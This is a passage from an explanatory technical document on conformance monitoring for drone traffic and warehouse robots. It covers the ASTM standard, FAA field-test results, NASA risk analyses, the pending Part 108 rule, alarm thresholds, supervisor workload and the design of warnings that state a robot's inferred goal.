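### Declared intents in drone traffic

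The providers follow ASTM's *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (F3548-21), published in 2021. ASTM is a standards organisation, and a UAS is a drone together with its control equipment. The operator files an operational intent, which lists one or more connected blocks of airspace, each with a start and an end time. The operator's service provider compares these blocks with those of other flights to find conflicts before take-off.

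The blocks include a margin for wind, navigation errors and late departures. The drone is usually required to stay inside them for 95% of the flight time. During the flight, the provider compares the drone's reported positions with the blocks and assigns the flight one of three main states.

| State | When it applies | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Activated | The drone is inside its blocks | The flight ends or becomes nonconforming or contingent |
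| Nonconforming | The drone is outside its blocks, or its position reports have stopped for too long | The drone returns to an agreed plan, or the flight becomes contingent |
| Contingent | The drone can no longer keep to its plan, or has been nonconforming for too long | The flight can only end |

When a flight becomes nonconforming or contingent, its provider notifies the providers of flights whose blocks are near or overlap its own. Those providers can ask for the drone's current position, and each affected operator decides whether to replan or take avoiding action. The standard doesn't specify the form of the message, so an operator may get a symbol on a map, a text message or an email.

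These notices report a departure that has already happened. The standard requires a provider to send 95% of them within 5 seconds, and a drone flying at 15 metres per second covers 75 metres in that time. The standard also excludes real-time collision avoidance, so a provider cannot claim compliance with it for that purpose.

Once a drone has left its route, the provider has to predict where it may go next and add new blocks covering those places. If the drone is expected to return to its route soon, one small block may be enough. If the operator has lost control, the provider may have to mark out everything within the drone's remaining range. Similarly, a monitor without a reliable estimate of a robot's goal can forecast all the positions the robot could reach.

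The standard does not prescribe how to calculate these blocks. According to Unmanned Airspace's *OneSky explains strategic deconfliction and monitoring*, the traffic company OneSky bases them on the drone's last known position, heading and speed. Using an inferred goal as well could make them much smaller. At 15 metres per second, a drone can reach any point in a circle of about 2.5 square kilometres within a minute, while a corridor 100 metres wide toward one destination covers only 0.09 square kilometres. But the blocks have to contain the drone wherever it goes, and it could leave a narrow corridor if the monitor had inferred the wrong goal. It would be safer to keep the wide block and use the inferred goal to decide which operators to warn first.

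### How quickly and accurately providers report departures

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, tested the standard with six service providers. Its *UTM Field Test (UFT) Final Report* (2023) gives separate results for New York and for Virginia and Texas.

| | New York | Virginia and Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 105 | 255 |
| Departures planned as part of the test | 36 | 16 |
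| Unplanned departures | 5 (5%) | 34 (13%) |
| Time within which providers sent 95% of notices | 4.5 seconds | 7.3 seconds |

In Virginia and Texas, unplanned departures usually happened because drones strayed outside their blocks, flights overran their time limits or the providers' software failed. The slowest notice in New York took 272 seconds, and the FAA says a network delay or a problem with the data may have caused this.

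New York's 5% is based on the number of departures, not how long they lasted. A ten-minute flight that strays for five seconds counts as one departure, although the drone was inside its blocks for more than 99% of the flight. The figure therefore doesn't show that drones can stay inside their blocks 95% of the time, which the FAA suggests it may indicate.

The notice times also leave out the time taken to detect the departure, because they start only when the provider changes the flight's state. *Analysis of UTM Tracking Performance for Conformance Monitoring* (2023) examined this earlier delay. The researchers measured how long position messages took over 4G and Bluetooth, then combined these delays with a simulation of a quadcopter subject to wind and navigation errors.

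In one test, the drone flew straight out of its block, and the researchers measured how long its tracked position took to leave too. In another, it flew a square route inside a corridor. They calculated precision, the share of reported time outside the corridor that was real, and recall, the share of real time outside that the monitor reported. A monitor with low precision gives many false alerts, and one with low recall misses many departures.

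Position messages are slightly out of date when they arrive. A monitor can correct for this by assuming that the drone has continued at its last reported velocity. This shortened the average detection delay but made the delay more variable and produced more false alerts, especially when messages were slow and velocity readings were poor. The correction is a particular problem at turns. If a drone turns a corner at 10 metres per second and the last message is one second old, the monitor may place it 10 metres past the corner, outside the corridor. A monitor that used the filed route could allow for the turn.

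The study also describes an earlier Bayesian monitor for aircraft that allows for uncertainty about when a turn begins. It estimates the probability of conformance for each of a range of possible starting times and raises an alarm when the weighted sum of these probabilities falls below a threshold.

Sending positions 2.5 times a second instead of once made the delay less variable but did not comparably improve the monitor's overall performance. Errors in the reported position affected the delay's variability most.

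Precision and recall were both lower when positions came from the drone's own navigation system instead of a separate tracker. If the navigation system has drifted, the drone may be outside its corridor while reporting that it is on course. The researchers caution that this result depends on how they modelled the errors.

A monitor should not send a message for every position outside the blocks. At one report per second, a ten-minute flight produces 600 reports, and a drone can be outside the blocks in 30 of them and still meet the 95% requirement. A supervisor who received 30 alerts during an acceptable flight would learn to ignore the next one.

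### What the notices contribute to safety

NASA researchers Xue, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Benefit Analysis of Conformance Monitoring for Situation Awareness in UTM*, estimate when agreed flight plans are safe enough on their own and when in-flight conformance monitoring is also needed. They assume that two drones cannot collide while both have valid plans. When a drone departs from its plan, its later blocks are wrong until someone updates them. On average, half the flight remains at that point, so if a share q of flights depart from their plans, a given block is wrong with probability q/2.

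For m flights per hour, their formula for the collision risk is

risk = R × [1 − (1 − q/2)^(m(m − 1))]

Here R is the collision risk without any coordination of plans. In Xue and colleagues' main case, R is 10⁻⁴ and the target risk is 10⁻⁷. At 50 flights per hour, the formula then gives a maximum q of about 8 × 10⁻⁷, or fewer than one departure in a million flights. Their conclusion gives a limit of 10⁻⁸, which matches their densest traffic case, where R is 10⁻².

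These limits are so strict because the formula treats the benefit of coordination as lost for all flights as soon as one pair has an invalid plan. Counting the loss only for pairs that include a departing drone would be more realistic. The risk is then about R × q, and the limit in the main case rises to one departure in 1,000 flights. The 5% rate in New York would still give a risk of 5 × 10⁻⁶, which is 50 times the target. Some of those departures may have been too brief to invalidate the rest of the plan, but the margin is large enough to support monitoring.

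The reduction in risk from the notices is less certain, because the analysis assumes that they arrive instantly and operators resolve every conflict. In the FAA's field test, operators who had to replan because of a higher-priority flight took an average of 74 seconds in New York and 162 seconds in Virginia and Texas. Individual times ranged from 9 seconds to 12 minutes. Some software required the operator to land the drone before replanning, and the FAA warns that the times in New York are not typical. Even so, a drone flying at 15 metres per second covers 1.1 kilometres in 74 seconds.

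Kuo, Xue and colleagues (2024) simulated a mix of normal and contingent flights in *Safety Assessment of Conformance Monitoring for Situational Awareness in UTM Operations*. They found that coordinated plans with conformance monitoring were safer than coordinated plans alone. *Foundational Simulation Modules for Future CMSA Safety Benefit Assessments* describes simulation tools that NASA has since developed for more detailed studies.

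### The pending US rule

The FAA has not yet made in-flight conformance monitoring a routine part of US drone operations. Its *NTAP Service Evaluation Matrix* (2024), guidance for approving traffic services, includes criteria for checking after flights whether an operator's drones generally keep to their plans, but none for monitoring them during a flight.

The proposed Part 108 rule would change how US operators get permission to fly drones beyond the pilot's sight. According to Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*, certified data providers would watch for possible collisions and check that drones keep to their flight plans. Operators could do this themselves if they met the requirements of a companion rule, Part 146.

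The FAA published the proposal in August 2025 and reopened part of it for comment in January 2026. The final text went to the White House's regulatory review office on 10 July 2026. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, gave 7 December as Congress's deadline for a final rule. The FAA missed that deadline, and Ryan (2026), in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on 8 December that the text was still under review.

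Under the proposal described in the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, operators that need a certificate because their flights carry higher risk would have to appoint flight coordinators to oversee the aircraft directly and intervene when necessary. Coordinators would not need a pilot certificate, so they may depend heavily on clear warnings. The FAA would decide case by case whether an operator may fly several drones at once.

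### How false alarms affect the supervisor

People who have checked many alarms and found nothing wrong tend to respond to later ones more slowly or not at all, which is often called the cry-wolf effect. Psychologists distinguish compliance, acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, trusting that all is well when it is silent. False alarms mainly reduce compliance, while missed violations mainly reduce reliance.

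Because of this effect, a monitor that detects more violations can prevent fewer violations. The table compares two alarm thresholds, using assumed figures for how often the supervisor acts in time.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Violations that trigger an alarm | 95% | 80% |
| Alarms that are real | 1 in 22 | 1 in 2 |
| Real alarms on which the supervisor acts in time | 50% | 90% |
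| Violations prevented | 48% | 72% |

An operator can replace the assumed figures with measured ones by recording the time from each alarm to the supervisor's first action. If responses slow over several weeks, the alarm threshold may be too low, even if the monitor's detection rate is unchanged.

Supervisors may come to distrust even a predictive monitor that works well, because its alarms come before anything is visibly wrong. When the corridor robot sets off an alarm in cell 5, the supervisor sees it moving normally in a permitted place. If the supervisor then stops the robot, they can't see whether it would have broken its specification.

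The operator can avoid this by checking the robot's orders and sensors after each stop. If the robot had an order to go to the bay, the alarm was probably correct. Telling the supervisor the result is as important as recording it, because otherwise the supervisor cannot learn which alarms were real.

### One supervisor and many robots

With several robots, an alarm may have to wait while the supervisor handles another. The table assumes that each robot raises one alarm per hour at a random time, and that each alarm takes 60 seconds to handle on average. The average wait comes from a standard queueing formula, which also assumes that handling times vary widely and that the supervisor handles alarms in the order they arrive.

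| Robots | Share of time spent on alarms | Average wait before the supervisor starts on a new alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17% | 12 seconds |
| 20 | 33% | 30 seconds |
| 30 | 50% | 60 seconds |
| 45 | 75% | 3 minutes |
| 50 | 83% | 5 minutes |

Even with 10 robots, the average wait is longer than the 8 seconds that the earlier delay calculation allowed for a person's whole response. With 30 robots, a new alarm waits a minute on average, even though the supervisor is free half the time.

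Reducing the number of alarms shortens the wait more than proportionally. If each of 30 robots raises an alarm every two hours instead of every hour, the average wait falls from 60 seconds to 20. This is another reason to have the monitor cancel doubtful alarms before they reach a person.

Real alarms also tend to come in groups. A blocked aisle can make ten robots take unexpected routes at once, so the supervisor gets ten alarms with one cause. The monitor could combine them into one message, such as "ten robots are avoiding aisle 4". It should also put the alarm with the least time left before the predicted violation at the top of the list.

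The FAA's field test raised a similar concern about resolving conflicts by hand as drone traffic becomes more complex. Its report suggests that automation could reduce pilots' workload.

### The lead time each response needs

In its approval guidance for services that help drones detect and avoid other aircraft, the FAA asks operators to draw up a timing budget, which must include control-link delays and the operator's response time. The same calculation shows which responses a supervisor still has time for when a warehouse alarm sounds.

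The table is for a robot that is driving toward a forbidden bay at 1.5 metres per second and can brake at 0.5 metres per second squared. The calculation assumes that a person takes 8 seconds to respond and that the robot takes 1 second to answer a question about its destination. For replanning, it uses the 74-second average from New York as a rough guide. Lead time here is the time the robot would take to reach the bay at its current speed.

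| Response | Distance covered | Lead time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Stop automatically | 2.25 m | 1.5 seconds |
| Ask the robot automatically, and stop it unless its answer is harmless | 3.75 m | 2.5 seconds |
| Slow to 0.5 m/s automatically, then let a person stop it | 5.25 m | 3.5 seconds |
| Let a person stop it from full speed | 14.25 m | 9.5 seconds |
| Let a person replan while it drives on | 111 m | 74 seconds |

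Having the robot slow down automatically when the alarm sounds reduces the lead time a person needs from 9.5 to 3.5 seconds. If the alarm sounds 12 metres before the bay, the supervisor has 6.5 seconds to order a stop if the robot continues at full speed, and 21.5 seconds if it slows down. A false alarm that the supervisor clears after 8 seconds makes the trip about 5 seconds longer.

Replanning is practical only if the robot is far from the bay or has already stopped. The supervisor usually has to replan after using one of the faster responses, because a stopped robot may block an aisle and leaves its task unfinished.

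Handing control to a backup controller can be about as quick as an automatic stop, but the manoeuvre the controller uses depends on the machine. A fixed-wing drone cannot stop in the air. If it flies at 15 metres per second and can turn at 0.5 radians per second, it must start turning at least 30 metres, or 2 seconds, before it would reach a boundary straight ahead. Ancel (2024) describes a NASA system that ranks the available manoeuvres for hazards such as a lost control link or an obstacle that is too close. The system can carry out a manoeuvre automatically or leave it to the pilot.

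The backup controller needs testing on the robot it will control, since the scripted recovery that Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tried on robot arms helped one policy but not another.

### Automatic fallback or a human decision

When only a few seconds remain, a supervisor cannot respond in time, so the only practical options are an automatic response or none. In the warehouse, a supervisor needs at least 9.5 seconds of warning to stop the robot when it is moving at full speed.

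Automatic responses can also create hazards. A robot that stops in a doorway can block an evacuation route, and a drone that lands at once may come down on a road. The designer has to choose a safe fallback for each place, such as hovering, turning back or continuing to the next clear area.

When there is more time and the evidence is ambiguous, a human check can be much cheaper than an automatic stop. To see this, measure all costs in units of one check. Suppose a violation costs 100 units and an unnecessary or necessary stop costs 20. Like the second check considered earlier, this one cancels 90% of false alarms and 5% of real ones. With violation probability p, the expected costs are:

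- ignore the alarm: 100p;
- stop the robot at once: 20;
- check first, then stop it unless the check clears the alarm: 3 + 22p.

| Violation probability | Ignore | Stop at once | Check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 20 | 3.4 |
| 30% | 30 | 20 | 9.6 |
| 90% | 90 | 20 | 22.8 |

With these costs, checking is best when the violation probability is between about 4% and 77%. If there is no time for a check, the robot should stop whenever the probability exceeds 20%. At a 30% risk, the monitor should therefore have a person check if there is a minute to spare, but stop the robot if there are only three seconds.

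If a violation could injure someone, the loss is far greater. If that loss is 2,000 units, the monitor should stop the robot once the risk reaches 1% when there is no time to check. Checking also becomes less worthwhile if it wrongly clears 5% of real alarms, and stopping at once is better whenever the risk is above about 14%.

The calculation assumes that the supervisor has information the monitor lacks. A supervisor who looks only at the robot's position on the same map will probably make the same inference as the monitor, but more slowly. With access to the work orders, a phone line to the loading bay or a camera, the supervisor may learn that the bay is open today, or that the robot is carrying the wrong load. If the operator cannot give supervisors any such source, there is little reason to delay an automatic response while they decide.

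The two can also be combined. At the first alarm, the robot slows down and the supervisor receives a message. The robot stops automatically if the supervisor has not answered by the last point at which stopping can still prevent the violation. If the supervisor is busy, the worst outcome is an unnecessary stop. If the robot instead continued unless someone objected, any missed message could lead to a violation.

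### An inferred goal as a reason the supervisor can check

For the corridor robot in cell 6, a monitor could show either of these messages:

- "64% risk of a violation within two steps";
- "82% likely to be heading for the bay, 18% for the dock. It has moved two cells toward the bay. 64% risk of entering it within two steps."

With the first message, the supervisor can do little except watch the robot or stop it. With the second, the supervisor can check the stated goal against the robot's work orders. If the orders include a trip to the bay, that would explain the movement and show which order to cancel. If they list only the dock, the robot may have a faulty sensor, and sending it a new route might not help.

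A warning that states the robot's goal also lets a supervisor predict what the robot should do next. If it is going to the bay, for example, it should continue to the right. The warning could name the next junction where the likely goals require different turns, so that a supervisor with enough time knows what to watch for.

A specific explanation can be convincing even when it is wrong. If the robot is going to a charger that is missing from the monitor's hypothesis set, the monitor may assign near certainty to the bay instead. The supervisor may then stop a harmless trip and look for a faulty order that does not exist.

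Such errors are common when violations are rare. If only 1 alarm in 22 is real and every alarm comes with the message "90% likely to be heading for the bay", the goal in the message is wrong about 21 times out of 22. Supervisors would soon stop believing the percentage. The operator should therefore compare the inferred goals with the robots' actual orders for past alarms, not just for routine trips, and correct the displayed probabilities to match.

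A wrong explanation is more dangerous if it is reassuring than if it is alarming. If the monitor wrongly shows that the robot is going to a charger next to the bay, the supervisor may dismiss a real warning without checking. The designer can reduce this risk by making the monitor always show the most probable forbidden goal, even when a harmless goal is more probable.

Asking the robot where it is going can reveal a wrong order but not a faulty position sensor. The simulated drones had the same weakness when they reported their positions from their own navigation systems. A robot run by a learned policy may repeat its instruction even when it is reaching for something else. A camera or an independent tracker is a better check in these cases.

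When the default hypothesis has most of the probability, the "movement unexplained" message should include the robot's recent path and the nearest forbidden region. Showing only the most probable named goal would hide the uncertainty. For example, the supervisor might see the bay listed as the leading destination when its probability was 20% and the default's was 70%.

Before relying on warnings that include the robot's inferred goal, an operator could test them with recorded alarms. One group of supervisors would see only the risk, a second would also see the most probable goal, and a third would see the alternative goals and the evidence too. Some of the goals shown should be wrong, in about the same proportion as in real use. The test should measure both how quickly supervisors respond and how often they dismiss correct alarms, because a plausible explanation could make their decisions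 faster but worse.
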